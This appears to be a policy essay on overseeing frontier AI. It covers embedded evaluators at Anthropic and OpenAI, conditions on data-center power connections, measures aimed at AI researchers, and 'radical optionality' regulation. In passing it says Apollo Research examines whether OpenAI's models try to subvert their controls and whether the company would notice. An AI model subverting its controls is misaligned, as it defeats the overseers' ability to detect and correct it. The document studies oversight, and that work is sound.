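Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators work inside the AI company, where they can examine models during training and see how staff respond to warnings.

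Amodei promised on September 12 to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. About a month later, the company gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the July attack, these terms:

- They get company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.
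- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.
- METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.
- Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can describe what kind of material is missing and say whether it agrees with the removal.

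Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements the company announced with four assessors on November 16 are more restrictive.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
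| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | Covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
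| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The first Transluce assessment lasts six weeks, and a second of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027. OpenAI and METR also plan a broader review of the company's monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

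Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read its internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

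An evaluator who could read staff discussions might have questioned OpenAI's decision in June to let its hacking test continue, but under the November terms an evaluator probably would not have seen those discussions. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also fears a chilling effect from OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the July attack. The stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration.

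The best evidence that deep access is useful comes from an earlier METR study of Anthropic, separate from the October arrangement. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and found things that outsiders could hardly have learned from Anthropic's public risk report. They concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

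The same study shows how redactions can weaken an assessment. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, as it said, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The October terms allow only narrower redactions, but these include details of model architecture, which could still cover a good deal.

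Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The evidence from banking is mildly encouraging. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2020 that banks receiving more attention from supervisors held less risky loans, without growing more slowly or earning less. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but, despite their legal powers, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

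METR has no such powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR acknowledges those ties. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will struggle just to keep up with the documents. These objections are good reasons to require access by law and pay for more examiners, but weak reasons to do without the six, who can at least warn the public.

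### Conditions on electricity connections

A government can use electricity as a lever before a data center opens, which is less crude than cutting the power in an emergency. Big sites need permission to connect to the grid. A regulator could grant it only if the operator disclosed its main customers, whether it would train or run advanced models, and what backup generators it had. The regulator could also require the operator to list which work it could interrupt and which hospitals or banks depended on the rest. In an emergency, officials would then know what a shutdown would disrupt.

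Quebec already does something similar with cryptocurrency. Hydro-Québec, the province's public electricity company, has a special rate for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment for mining or maintaining a cryptocurrency. With two hours' notice, it can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer that declared a different use but is found mining within five years of connection may face extra costs. An electricity company can therefore distinguish between uses of computers and prepare to interrupt one of them, though this doesn't show that such rules would make AI safer.

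Grid companies can't judge whether a model is dangerous, so another authority would have to check the operator's claims. Similarly, a utility may already wait for an electrical inspector's approval before it connects a building. The rules would also take years to have much effect, because they would apply mainly to new or expanding sites.

The main criticism is that operators could avoid the rules by generating their own power or building abroad. The rules would also miss small installations. The eight chips that can run one copy of Kimi K3 draw roughly 15 kilowatts with their supporting equipment, well below even Quebec's limit. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need more than 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

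### Measures aimed at researchers

Only a small number of experts know how to build the most advanced models. Barnett and Scher list measures aimed at these experts among the neglected ways to control AI development. A government could pay them to work on safety, change immigration rules to attract them to countries that had agreed to restrict AI, or monitor whether they were doing forbidden work.

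Barnett and Scher suggest studying what happened to Soviet weapons scientists after 1991. Western governments paid the scientists to do civilian research, fearing that poverty would lead them to sell their skills to hostile states. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. Once the programs existed, grants could reach scientists within months.

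Paying AI researchers to change jobs would be much harder than paying Russian scientists to do so in the 1990s. Many of those scientists earned very little, so a modest grant made a big difference, while leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. Monitoring AI researchers would also threaten their freedom to work and publish, and a government could abuse it to control critics.

AI that does research weakens this lever further. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although people still direct the research. Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

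Even if AI lets each researcher do 12 times as much work, persuading half of them to leave still halves the output. But once AI can direct research itself, a company can replace the people who leave by running more copies of a model. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would play a larger role soon, and OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If a program to persuade researchers to leave takes two years to set up, it could therefore stop being useful around the time it starts.

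### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate advanced AI without yet restricting it much, a strategy they call "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. Their military uses will eventually require some government oversight.
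4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

Under these proposals, governments would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies protect their model weights. They would also write rules that take effect only if a specified danger appears, and let agencies update definitions. Winter and Bullock illustrate the need for updates with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill of 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

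Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical mainly in how much it asks governments to spend. They argue that, given the stakes, a measure is worth funding even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted. Money seems to be part of the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. But slow procedures and a lack of urgency also hinder hiring, as does pay.

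Officials with more power to act may act too soon. Winter and Bullock accept this danger and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's use of such powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. Their plan would therefore help officials use the existing fast levers more precisely but add few new ones. Nobody has tested the whole strategy, and the evidence for it is mostly historical. Winter and Bullock contrast the American government's successful restraint toward the early internet with a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made obsolete.

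A more fundamental objection is that governments may lose the ability to restrict AI as chips and knowledge spread, which is Barnett's reason for acting early. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will cause $100 billion of harm, and a restriction that costs $10 billion would prevent 80% of it. Acting now would gain $6 billion on average. If the government could wait two years, learn whether the danger was real and act only if it was, it would gain $14 billion on average, provided the restriction still worked as well.

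If the restriction lost half its effectiveness during the two-year wait, waiting would gain only $6 billion, the same as acting now. A restriction that loses 30% of its effectiveness each year reaches that point just before the two years end. Waiting is even worse if the harm might occur before the evidence arrives.

Winter and Bullock partly answer this objection, since protecting weights keeps dangerous models from spreading while governments prepare. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term risk, because authoritarian states would continue the research. But their plan doesn't track chips. Counting new chips as they leave the factory would cost developers very little, so governments could add it to the plan without giving up the light regulation Winter and Bullock want.
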